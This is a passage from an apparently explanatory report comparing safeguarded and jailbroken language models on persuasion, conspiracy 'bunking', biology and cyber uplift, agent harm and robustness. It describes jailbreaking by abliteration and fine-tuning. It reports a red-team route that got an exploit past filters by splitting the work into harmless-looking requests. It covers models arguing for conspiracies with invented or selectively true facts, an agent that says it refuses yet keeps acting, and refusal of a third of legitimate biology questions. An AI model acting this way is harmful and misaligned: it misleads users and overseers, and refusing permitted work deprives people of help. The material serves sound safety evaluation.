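| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The released versions, which had full safety training, refused both scenarios. Both requests were openly malicious, so these versions might still help with a less obvious request or with part of a campaign. Anthropic judged that even the helpful-only Opus 5 would need a person to direct many steps of a real campaign.

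Refusals can also be less reliable over a longer conversation. Anthropic sent 300 harmful requests about elections to Mythos 5.1, one at a time, and 99.67% of its responses were harmless. In a separate test with simulated users who gradually pushed for more, it responded appropriately in only 90% of conversations. When one user repeatedly asked it to make a list of fake political supporters, it kept refusing, but its refusals described how someone could make one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the released Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in tests of longer conversations about influence operations.

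### How closely the tests resemble misuse

The harmful goal is explicit in the Attempt to Persuade Eval, but someone trying to misuse a model might hide it. For example, Anthropic describes a request for tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people. Opus 5 declined because the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign, but another model might treat the request as a harmless writing task. A model's safeguards may therefore work less well against disguised requests than a low attempt rate on open ones suggests.

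The standard prompt describes the exercise as research and urges the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Removing both sentences lowered Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on plainly harmful statements to 75%, which is still very high. Kowal and colleagues also tested five roles in place of the research description, including an online debater, a peer supporter and a political strategist. GPT-4o and a small Llama model behaved much as before, so the high rates don't depend on presenting the task as research.

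Real influence operations may not involve a model talking directly to its target. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts and seldom use only one platform. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes influence operations and scams among the misuse the company disrupted over eight months. A one-to-one conversation may resemble a scam fairly well, but it differs from writing a hundred short posts for an operator. Anthropic's simulated campaign is closer to that kind of work.

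In Kowal's main experiments, the simulated listener always starts out rejecting the statement, although the test's software can simulate other starting beliefs. A model might respond quite differently to someone already drawn to a violent cause, who might welcome the argument. The listener matters even more in MakeMePay, where the result depends on how easily GPT-4o, as the listener, can be persuaded to give money. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reuses that game to study how to make simulated listeners behave more like people.

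An explicit instruction to persuade also does not test whether a model would persuade people on its own initiative. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their statements on undermining human control, since a model with its own aims might build trust slowly and hide what it was doing. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examines the persuasion techniques models use in everyday conversations. It also simulates the users, to avoid exposing real people to psychological harm, and warns that the results may not carry over to real conversations.

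## Effects on what people believe

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults to measure whether a model can change real people's minds, which tests with simulated listeners can't show. One experiment used a jailbroken version of GPT-4o and another the safeguarded version, and the two changed people's beliefs by almost the same amount. The safeguarded version almost never refused to argue for a conspiracy theory, so jailbreaking had very few refusals to remove. The similar results therefore may not mean that GPT-4o's safeguards did little to limit the harm it could do as a persuader.

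### How the conspiracy experiments worked

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for both believing and doubting it. A language model checked that the answer showed ambivalence and summarized the theory in one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue.

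The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed either to argue for the theory (bunking) or to argue against it (debunking). The chatbot began by responding to the participant's description. Participants could send up to ten messages but sent four or five on average, and a typical conversation with GPT-4o lasted five to six minutes. Participants then rated the same sentence again, and the change in this rating was the main result.

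Because bunking exposes people to false claims, everyone assigned to it also received a corrective debriefing. They first read that the chatbot might have made things up. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Afterward, they rated their belief a third time.

The experiments differed mainly in the model and its instructions:

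| Study | Model | Instructions on evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jailbroken GPT-4o | May invent it | 1,092 |
| 2 | Safeguarded GPT-4o | May invent it | 814 |
| 3 | Safeguarded GPT-4o | Must be accurate | 818 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, all safeguarded | May invent it | 1,272 |

### Jailbroken and safeguarded GPT-4o

The research organisation FAR.AI made the jailbroken version by fine-tuning GPT-4o to refuse as little as possible while keeping its abilities. The jailbroken version raised belief by 13.6 points when bunking and lowered it by 12.1 points when debunking. The safeguarded version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

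The jailbroken version had a 1.74-point advantage at bunking, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.9. The data are compatible with no advantage and with one about a third as large as the safeguarded version's effect. The two versions would count as equivalent under a bound of 5 points set in advance, but not under a bound of 2 points.

A ceiling effect limits what this comparison can show. The researchers used Kowal and colleagues' test of persuasion attempts and found that both versions attempted bunking in 97% of conversations. Jailbreaking had increased attempts considerably on plainly harmful subjects such as mass murder, where the safeguarded GPT-4o often refused.

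The comparison would have other weaknesses even if the safeguarded version had refused more often. The researchers randomly assigned people to bunking or debunking, but not to a version of GPT-4o. They tested each version in a separate experiment with different participants, and decided to compare the two only afterwards.

Participants also chose their own conspiracy theories, and beliefs about some theories are much easier to change than beliefs about others. Across all four experiments, the gap between the average change after bunking and after debunking was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an "inside job", but 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51. If another tenth of the participants in one experiment had discussed 9/11 instead of Area 51, its overall gap would be about 2 points wider. The gaps for the two versions of GPT-4o, 25.7 and 24.8 points, differ by only 0.9.

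The jailbroken version also wrote less, about 820 words per conversation compared with about 1,250 for the safeguarded version. If longer arguments persuade better, this could have hidden part of the jailbroken version's advantage. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether length matters for debunking, using people who already believed a conspiracy theory. When the researchers told GPT-4 to keep its replies as short as possible while still persuading, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226. Belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the longer replies, so the shorter replies showed no sign of being less persuasive. But the experiment didn't test bunking, and it could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so it can't rule out an effect of length big enough to distort a 1.74-point difference.

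Ratings can also drift between two measurements when nobody is trying to change them. None of the four conspiracy experiments had a group that discussed something unrelated, but *Just the Facts* did, and belief in that group fell by 1.4 points after conversations on topics such as cats and dogs. Those participants had started with strong beliefs, which leave more room to fall, so people near the middle of the scale may drift less. Drift of this size is small compared with a change of 12 points, but it's about as large as the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

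### More false claims, even when debunking

Jailbreaking seems to have made GPT-4o less accurate at debunking, a task its safeguards had never blocked. The jailbroken version made false claims 11.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the safeguarded version. The researchers had one language model pick out the checkable claims and another, with web access, score each from 0 to 100 for truth. They counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

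Both versions had permission to invent evidence, so the instructions don't explain the difference. The fine-tuning is the most likely cause, although differences in the participants and theories could have contributed. Abliterated models also lost some truthfulness in the studies described earlier, which suggests that more than one method of removing safeguards has this side effect.

A less accurate debunker could be a problem even if it persuades equally well. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory because of an invented fact may return to it after learning that the fact was false. The experiments didn't follow people long enough to test this.

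### Telling the model to be truthful

In Study 3, the researchers changed only the safeguarded model's instructions. They no longer permitted it to invent evidence and told it to persuade people using only accurate, truthful arguments. Bunking then raised belief by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2.

Debunking worked about as well as before. The researchers call its effect statistically equivalent across the three GPT-4o experiments, but they base this only on finding no significant difference. Still, the instruction clearly weakened bunking more than debunking.

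The instruction made the model attempt bunking less often (in 85.2% of conversations) and made its attempts less persuasive. In the other 14.8%, the model often began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, about as much as if the researchers had asked the model to debunk it.

A short formula separates the two:

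**average change = (attempt rate × change when attempted) + ((1 − attempt rate) × change when not attempted)**

The published figures for Study 3 give every term except the change when the model attempted bunking:

**4.55 = (0.852 × change when attempted) + (0.148 × −14.4)**

Solving this gives a rise of about 7.8 points when the model attempted bunking. The result is approximate because the researchers adjusted the overall average and the −14.4 differently. But it fits their finding that attempts under the truth instruction kept 64% of the safeguarded model's usual bunking effect, since 7.8 is 66% of 11.9.

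The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. Study 2 has no separate published result for the 3% of conversations without an attempt. If belief fell by 14.4 points in those too, the safeguarded model's attempts raised it by about 12.7 points. If the truth instruction had reduced only the attempt rate, the average increase in belief would have fallen from 11.9 points to about 8.7. The rest of the fall, to 4.55, would come from less persuasive attempts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to comply, but by this estimate non-compliance accounts for less than half of it.

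The calculation assumes that the conversations in which the model made an attempt are comparable across the two studies, but they may not be. A truthful model may give up on the theories with the least evidence, leaving the easier ones. To reduce this problem, the researchers also estimated whether the model would have complied with the opposite instruction in each conversation, and compared only the conversations in which it would have complied with either. Bunking was still 3.1 points less effective than debunking, but the interval ran from almost zero to 6.1.

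The researchers also didn't preregister Study 3, so they label its results exploratory. Its participants were younger than those in Study 2, averaging 48 years old instead of 59, although age didn't reliably predict in the pooled data how much people's beliefs changed. The researchers removed the permission to lie and added the demand for truth at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

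The truth instruction also offers little protection against deliberate misuse. A company could add it to its own chatbot, but someone writing a model's instructions in order to spread conspiracy theories would leave it out.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how much removing refusals could have contributed to the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. If jailbreaking had turned all the safeguarded version's missing attempts into successful ones, 3% of conversations would have changed from a 14.4-point fall to a 12.7-point rise, increasing the average by 0.8 points. Any larger advantage would have to come from more persuasive arguments or from differences between the experiments.

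### Misleading people with true statements

Most of what GPT-4o said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate, even when it had permission to lie. The jailbroken version's claims for these theories were false 26.5% of the time. Among conversations in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points with the jailbroken version, 11.5 with the safeguarded version and 5.1 when the model was instructed to be truthful.

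Paltering means selecting true facts to create a false impression. For example, someone might mention that NASA probably erased its original recordings of the first moonwalk but leave out that copies of the broadcast survive. This can make a faked landing sound more plausible without saying anything false. Checking each claim separately wouldn't catch this, because the speaker misleads through what they omit and the conclusion they encourage.

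These results don't prove that accurate claims mislead as effectively as false ones. The researchers didn't randomly assign how accurate the model's arguments were, and a model can argue more accurately for a theory with real evidence behind it. One common topic was whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is a more open question than whether the Moon landings happened. So some of the rise in belief may have been a reasonable response to evidence.

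Debunking seems to work mainly by supplying evidence. In *Just the Facts*, one group talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, and belief fell by only 3.8 points, about a third of the usual effect. Telling participants in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, or presenting the conversation as a debate, made no detectable difference. If bunking also depends on apparent evidence, it makes sense that a demand for accuracy would hurt it most, because a model that can't invent evidence has less to present when the theory is false. But nobody has run the same tests on bunking.

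Other research suggests that people are bad at telling when a model is misleading them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues asked people questions about science, probability and logic, then had a language model argue for an answer to some of the questions. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the advice of a consistently wrong model 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a consistently right one. Without that feedback, which people rarely get in a conversation about a conspiracy theory, the figures were 48% and 38%.

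It's less clear whether people prefer a chatbot that misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues report in their summary that participants found the bunking chatbot more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. But when they pooled data from all four experiments, using only conversations in which the model complied, participants rated the debunking chatbots higher. The difference could depend on which models or conversations the analysis includes, so the ratings are weak evidence for either preference.

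### What happened with newer models

In Study 4, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four newer models as well as to bunking or debunking. When the researchers asked for bunking, the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Attempted bunking | False claims when bunking | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
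| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Models that lied more did not generally persuade more. Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini or Grok but raised belief at least as much. The comparison covers only a few models, which differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence about the effect of lying itself. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro during the experiment, so the Gemini row combines results from both models.

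GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it usually argued against the theory instead of only refusing. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly declined in 15.6%. If its attempts at bunking had raised belief by 20 points, roughly as the other models' did, and it had refused in all other conversations and left belief unchanged, the average would have risen by about 4 points instead of falling by 14. A compliance rate does not distinguish between refusing and arguing against the theory.

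A jailbroken GPT-5.2 might therefore behave very differently from the safeguarded one. If it argued for conspiracy theories as effectively as the other three models, belief would rise by 16 to 23 points instead of falling by 14, a difference of 30 to 37 points. The measured difference between the two versions of GPT-4o was under 2 points. The GPT-5.2 figure is a projection, because the researchers didn't test a jailbroken version. Its arguments for conspiracy theories might stay weak if jailbreaking removed its refusals but not its tendency to make accurate claims.

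Study 4 randomly assigned people to models, but it also can't isolate the effect of safety training because the four models come from different companies and differ in their training data, size and style. GPT-5.2 shows that a capable model can resist instructions to promote conspiracy theories, but its lead over the others can't be attributed to safeguards alone.

### Believing a theory and posting about it

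People may come to believe something without telling anyone else. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five language models rated how strongly each post supported the theory. The researchers counted participants as willing to post in favour if their post supported the theory and they rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50 on a 100-point scale.

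Debunking changed these intentions much more than bunking did. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against rose by 22.2. After bunking, the share willing to post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, by about the same with Grok and by 4.1 with Gemini, but chance could plausibly explain each rise. With GPT-5.2, it fell by 20.8 points.

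Debunking had about three times the effect of bunking on posting in conversations where the model complied, and 28 times the effect across all conversations. The larger ratio is mostly due to models refusing or arguing the other side, so it partly measures safeguards. The threefold difference is more relevant to a jailbroken model because it seems to come from the participants' own caution, as people may hesitate to post something that could turn out to be false and embarrass them.

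Participants may have reported the beliefs they thought the researchers wanted. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues reply that such politeness should also have affected posting, which bunking barely changed. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since changing a private rating to please a researcher is easier than saying you would defend a conspiracy theory in public. To defend the use of mock posts, they cite earlier evidence that stated intentions predict real sharing fairly well.

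### How long the effects last, and for whom

Nobody knows how long the effect of bunking would have lasted, because the researchers corrected it within minutes. After the correction, people typically believed the theory less than they had at the start. This is reassuring about the debriefing, but few people outside an experiment get such a thorough correction. The correcting model had the whole conversation and the instructions given to the model that had misled the participant. Someone misled at home would have to suspect a problem and then find a reliable answer to claims made up just for them.

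There is better evidence that debunking lasts. Carnegie Mellon University, where Costello works, reports that in an earlier experiment with people who believed a conspiracy theory, a chatbot reduced belief by 20% on average, and participants were nearly as sceptical two months later. Bunking might last as long, or it might fade as people come across contrary evidence, but testing this would mean leaving people misled for weeks.

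The conspiracy experiments also included only undecided people. This was sensible, because undecided people could move in either direction and the researchers avoided strengthening anyone's firm beliefs. But it makes the results a poor guide to how well a model could convert a sceptic or radicalise a believer. It could also hide an advantage for the truth, since Jones and colleagues found that true arguments beat false ones only among people who were already very confident in their answer.

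Even undecided people differed a lot in how easily they were persuaded. The estimated gap between the effects of bunking and debunking was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter and 39.1 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views were not reliably related to persuadability. A jailbroken model could therefore do more harm than average among people who trust AI but seldom use it.

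All the participants were American adults from an online research panel, and results from one country may not carry over to another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Responses differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries.

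### Other experiments with people

No other experiment with human participants from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a safeguarded and a jailbroken version of one model, although two come close. The DeepMind study varied the model's instructions. Gemini had instructions to pursue a hidden goal in every conversation, and for some participants it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

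In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's messages contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. But the two sets of instructions didn't differ significantly in their effects on people's beliefs or behaviour. Both worked better than the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to agree to sign a petition, but neither significantly increased donations.

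The results were different for other subjects. In conversations about investments, asking the model to manipulate people made them more likely to strengthen a belief they already leaned towards. In conversations about health supplements, it made them more likely to switch sides. So a jailbroken version that manipulates more often may persuade more people on some subjects but not on others.

The second experiment did use a jailbroken model but not the safeguarded original. For *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an abliterated version of Llama 3.1 8B. It still refused to make a text more persuasive, so they trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories until it complied. They then trained some copies further on persuasive arguments. Finally, 835 Americans either read texts on ten political questions,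 written by one of these models or by GPT-4, or read a neutral text for comparison.

The texts from the model with extra persuasion training changed attitudes 73% more than those from the model trained only on conspiracy pages. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral texts, although the researchers asked GPT-4 to be persuasive and to tailor its texts to each reader. The gains from persuasion training were modest, and the researchers measured attitudes only right after people read the texts.

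Because the experiment didn't include the original Llama, it can't show how abliteration affected persuasion. It does show that training unrelated to refusal can make a model more persuasive. Someone comparing the final model with the safeguarded Llama could easily have credited the whole difference to the missing safeguards. To measure how safeguards affect belief, researchers would need to randomly assign people to the safeguarded or jailbroken version of the same model, on a subject where the safeguarded version often refuses but the risk to participants is low. Conspiracy theories would now be a suitable subject for such a test of GPT-5.2, though they never were for GPT-4o.

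## How much dangerous help safeguards hold back

Researchers can correct a false belief after an experiment, but they can't let volunteers find out whether a model's advice on weapons works. Even publishing realistic dangerous questions with expert answers would be a security risk. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore estimate usable dangerous capability indirectly. They measure how often a model complies with dangerous requests and how accurately it answers harmless questions on related subjects, then multiply the two:

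**usable dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate**

The safety gap is the jailbroken version's score minus the safeguarded version's. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 80% of the harmless questions correctly both before and after jailbreaking. If the safeguarded version complies with 5% of dangerous requests and the jailbroken version with 95%, their scores are 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the safety gap is 0.72.

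### Results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this measure to two families of open-weight chat models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). They jailbroke the models by abliteration and, separately, by further training on compliant answers to harmful requests. They measured accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in WMDP and compliance on their own set of dangerous requests.

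The table shows the biology results for the abliterated version of every model except the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The team couldn't abliterate that model, so its row uses the version with further training. The safety gaps are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures, which are rounded.

| Model | Accuracy, safeguarded | Compliance, safeguarded | Compliance, jailbroken | Safety gap |
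|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 67% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 85% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 98% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 39% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 99% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 92% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 99% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 100% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 98% | 0.65 |

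Jailbreaking changed the accuracy of these models by at most two percentage points, so their safety training seems to have left their knowledge in place. Four of the six safeguarded Llamas complied with at most 3% of the biology requests. The other two, both with 70 billion parameters, complied far more often, and nobody has explained why. The paper's graphs leave out Llama 3.1 70B on the grounds that its results overlap with those of Llama 3.3 70B, but the safeguarded Llama 3.1 70B complied more than twice as often as the safeguarded Llama 3.3 70B.

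The safeguarded Qwen models complied much more readily than most of the Llamas, especially at the smaller sizes. The smallest Qwen, which isn't in the table, already complied with 74% of the biology requests. Abliteration failed on it, and further training lowered its compliance to 51%, so its safety gap was about −0.15. The further training seems to have done more to damage the model than to remove any safeguards.

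The gap also depends on how the safeguards are removed. Further training on harmful examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance to only 73%, for a gap of 0.53 instead of 0.73. Training on harmless examples raised it to between 74% and 86%, so someone could remove most of the safeguards' effect by accident.

Training on harmful examples also made the models worse at writing answers. Dombrowski and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade replies to 100 harmless trivia questions. This training typically lowered the score by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the largest Llama lost only 5. Abliteration hardly changed the Llamas' scores. The safety gap relies on multiple-choice accuracy, so it doesn't reflect this loss of quality.

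### What makes the gap grow

The safety gap doesn't always widen as models get larger, although Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that it does. The scores of the jailbroken versions rise with size. But among the abliterated Llamas, the gap grows from 0.36 at 1 billion parameters to 0.73 at 8 billion, then falls to 0.66 or 0.50 at 70 billion, because the safeguarded versions of the 70-billion-parameter models already comply with many requests.

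When jailbreaking leaves accuracy unchanged, the formula simplifies:

**safety gap = accuracy × (jailbroken compliance − safeguarded compliance)**

If compliance goes from almost zero to almost one, the term in brackets is close to one and the safety gap nearly equals the accuracy, as with Llama 3.1 8B, where both are 0.73. If abliteration had worked as well on the 405-billion-parameter model as on the 70-billion ones, its gap would be about 0.82. That increase would mostly reflect the increase in accuracy from 73% to 85%, which can be measured with a multiple-choice test without any jailbreaking.

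Accuracy explains less of the growth among the smaller Llamas. Between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the abliterated versions' compliance also rose, from 67% to 98%. If compliance had stayed at 67%, the jailbroken score would have risen from 0.38 to about 0.50 instead of 0.73. Much of the apparent growth in danger therefore came from abliteration working better on the 8-billion-parameter model.

In the Qwen family, the safety gap grew by 0.55 between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, mostly because of better safeguards. The jailbroken score rose by 0.21, while the safeguarded score fell by 0.34 because the larger model refused more often. A developer can therefore widen the gap by making the released model safer.

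A small gap can also be misleading. Llama 3.1 70B has a smaller gap than Llama 3.1 8B, but it scores higher both with safeguards and when jailbroken (0.82 compared with 0.73 when jailbroken). The jailbroken score is therefore a better measure than the gap of what an attacker could get from a model.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would score about 0.25 by guessing. The largest Llama's accuracy is about 1.5 times that of the smallest (85% and 57%), but the ratio rises to almost 1.9 when the scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1 (0.80 and 0.43).

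For the same reason, gaps in different subjects aren't directly comparable. Llama 3.3 70B has a gap of 0.66 in biology and 0.51 in cybersecurity, although abliteration raised compliance to 99% or more in both. Its accuracy was 82% on the biology questions and only 57% on the cybersecurity ones. It may know less about cybersecurity, or those questions may be harder.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is equally likely to know the answer whether it complies or refuses. If a model knows 80% of the answers and complies with half the requests, the formula gives a correct answer rate of 40%. The actual rate could range from 30%, if the model refuses only requests whose answers it knows, to 50%, if it refuses every request whose answer it doesn't know.

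This matters little when the safeguarded version refuses nearly everything and the jailbroken version almost nothing. In the first example, with compliance rates of 5% and 95%, the gap could only be between 0.70 and 0.80. It matters much more for Qwen2.5 7B, whose safeguarded version complied with 43% of biology requests. The formula gives a gap of 0.41 for that model, but the gap could be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.56.

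Even these ranges use harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The measure could be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions or if jailbreaking makes them less capable (the "jailbreak tax"). It could also be too low, because a real user could ask follow-up questions or give the model tools. The only way to find out is to test both willingness and ability on the same tasks.

### Biology tests closer to practice

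Evaluators now use tests that resemble laboratory work more closely than multiple-choice questions do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These results don't measure how much of that ability safeguards hold back.

In April 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models on biology relevant to security, evaluated two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's biology filters were off, but the models still had their refusal training. The later version refused none of the 322 questions about practical virology and scored 52.0%, higher than any of the specialists who had taken the test.

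That test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so GPT-5.5 had little reason to refuse. A comparison based on this test alone would probably find almost no safety gap. To measure the gap, a test needs to include tasks that the safeguarded version refuses, but evaluators are most reluctant to publish those tasks.

Some evaluators estimate a model's ability without jailbreaking it, by scoring only the questions it answers. SecureBio reports these scores alongside the ordinary ones. The method is unreliable when refusals are common. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. The questions it answered may have been the easiest or the least sensitive, so its high score is weak evidence of how it would have done on the others.

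A helpful-only model avoids most of this problem, so Anthropic used one for several of Mythos 5.1's biology scores. But estimating the safety gap would also require the released version's scores on the same tasks.

The expert tests also show why accuracy on knowledge questions differs from practical help. Biology experts, who generally used the helpful-only version, gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it could save an expert meaningful time. They also found calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. The same jailbroken model could therefore be much more useful to an expert than to a beginner, which a single score can't show.

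Removing a model's refusals doesn't always make it highly dangerous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these open-weight models stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in biology and cybersecurity even after adversarial fine-tuning.

### Refusals that still help

A model can refuse a task and still help with it. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 tasks that required biological software, and the model partly or completely refused one of the more sensitive tasks in 23% of runs. Even in those runs, it typically submitted a partly correct answer. In one task from a separate protein-design set, every run included a refusal, but the model often went on to research a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original requirements.

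Evaluators have to grade what the model actually provided, whether or not it also refused. Scoring these refusals as zero would exaggerate how much the safeguards held back, and leaving them out would discard the runs that reveal the most about the safeguards.

Automatic judges may not yet be reliable enough to measure how much dangerous help safeguards hold back. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested whether three families of judge models could reliably tell how much useful detail remained in answers about biology after controlled edits. Across 7,200 judgements, none met the standards for accuracy and consistency Mahato had set in advance. Mahato therefore draws no conclusion about whether the safeguards examined removed dangerous content.

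Mahato also shows how easily an evaluator could credit an added filter for refusals that came from the model's provider. The study added filters to commercial models and compared how the combined systems treated matched pairs of questions, one with potential for misuse and one harmless. Two systems built on Claude Opus intervened much more often on the riskier questions. Refusals from Claude's provider alone accounted for a gap of 55.3 percentage points between the two kinds of question. One added filter reduced that gap by 4.3 points, and the other didn't change it.

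Safeguards also hold back legitimate help, which the safety gap doesn't measure. In an earlier part of Mahato's study, provider refusals blocked 33.1% of the legitimate biology questions sent to Claude Opus 4.8, but none of those sent to Gemini 3.5. No filter added afterwards could restore the blocked answers.

### Cybersecurity help from the same weights

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, which makes them a rare opportunity to compare system-level safeguards. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a fully working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts at known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. The older Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131. The test is easier than a real attack because it leaves out some of the browser's main defences and gives the model crashes to start from.

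Anthropic doesn't report Fable 5.1's scores on these tests. It says that Fable's filters consistently triggered in all its tests of cyber capability and passed the requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable performs almost exactly like that older model. Fable's users therefore still get some help, and the filters hold back only the additional help that Mythos 5.1 would give beyond Opus 4.8. Counting every blocked request as zero help would overstate the filters' effect.

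Testing one request at a time can also miss help that adds up across several requests. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws, and never got a complete attack from Fable alone. But in four sessions, they obtained a working exploit by combining Fable's answers to harmless-looking requests with work from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have achieved similar results without Fable. If so, Fable's answers added little to what the testers could already do.

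### Harmful tasks for agents

An agent can do harm by taking actions as well as by giving information. AgentHarm, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to measure harm from actions. It gives agents openly harmful tasks that take several steps with simulated tools, and scores both whether they refuse and how much of each task they complete. In the original tests, several leading models of the time carried out many of the tasks without being jailbroken, and jailbroken agents could still act coherently over several steps.

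Those models are now obsolete, and current ones refuse most openly harmful tasks in developers' tests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on 61 malicious coding requests, running each request ten times without the additional filters it may use in its products. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 83.6%. But on 112 harmful computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% and Opus 5 93.8%. A model's refusal rate on one kind of agent task is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

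These refusal rates describe only the safeguarded versions. To estimate a safety gap, Anthropic would also have to run the helpful-only versions and score how well they did the tasks. Its simulated influence campaigns come closer to a full comparison. In those tests, the safeguards of Mythos 5.1 withheld almost all the help that the test could measure.

Agent tests also need to score what a model does separately from what it says. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it was refusing, then kept using its tools until it had partly or fully completed the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that grade the safety of an agent's actions as well as its final reply, and reports that Astra avoids harmful actions better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

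Even a low refusal rate can greatly reduce how often a jailbroken agent finishes long tasks. An agent with a 5% chance of refusing each request would look almost fully jailbroken in a test of single requests, where it would comply 95% of the time. But if a task has 20 necessary steps, with the same chance of refusal at each, and any refusal ends the task, the agent would finish only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its attempts. An agent that makes a fatal mistake at 5% of steps would do equally badly. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that failed steps can't be retried. A persistent user who can retry them could get much further.

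Jailbreaks may also impair an agent's work more than its short answers, as Zhu and colleagues found in their preliminary test. Multiplying an agent's compliance rate on single requests by its score on multiple-choice questions could therefore greatly overestimate what the jailbroken agent can finish unaided.

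## How well safeguards resist removal

A jailbroken version shows what a model can do without its safeguards, but not how hard it was to remove them. Robustness is how much refusal remains after attacks by people with different levels of access, time, money and skill, so a single refusal rate can't describe it. For example, a model might still refuse 90% of harmful requests after a beginner has spent an afternoon attacking it, but only 5% after an expert has spent a week.

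Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare model safeguards to household safes. One safety rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues argue that claims about language models should state their limits just as clearly.

### Robustness at different levels of access

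Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't change its weights. They also have to get past the host's filters and account controls, and the host can fix weaknesses it learns about. A request that a filter blocks should count as refused here, because the user gets no answer.

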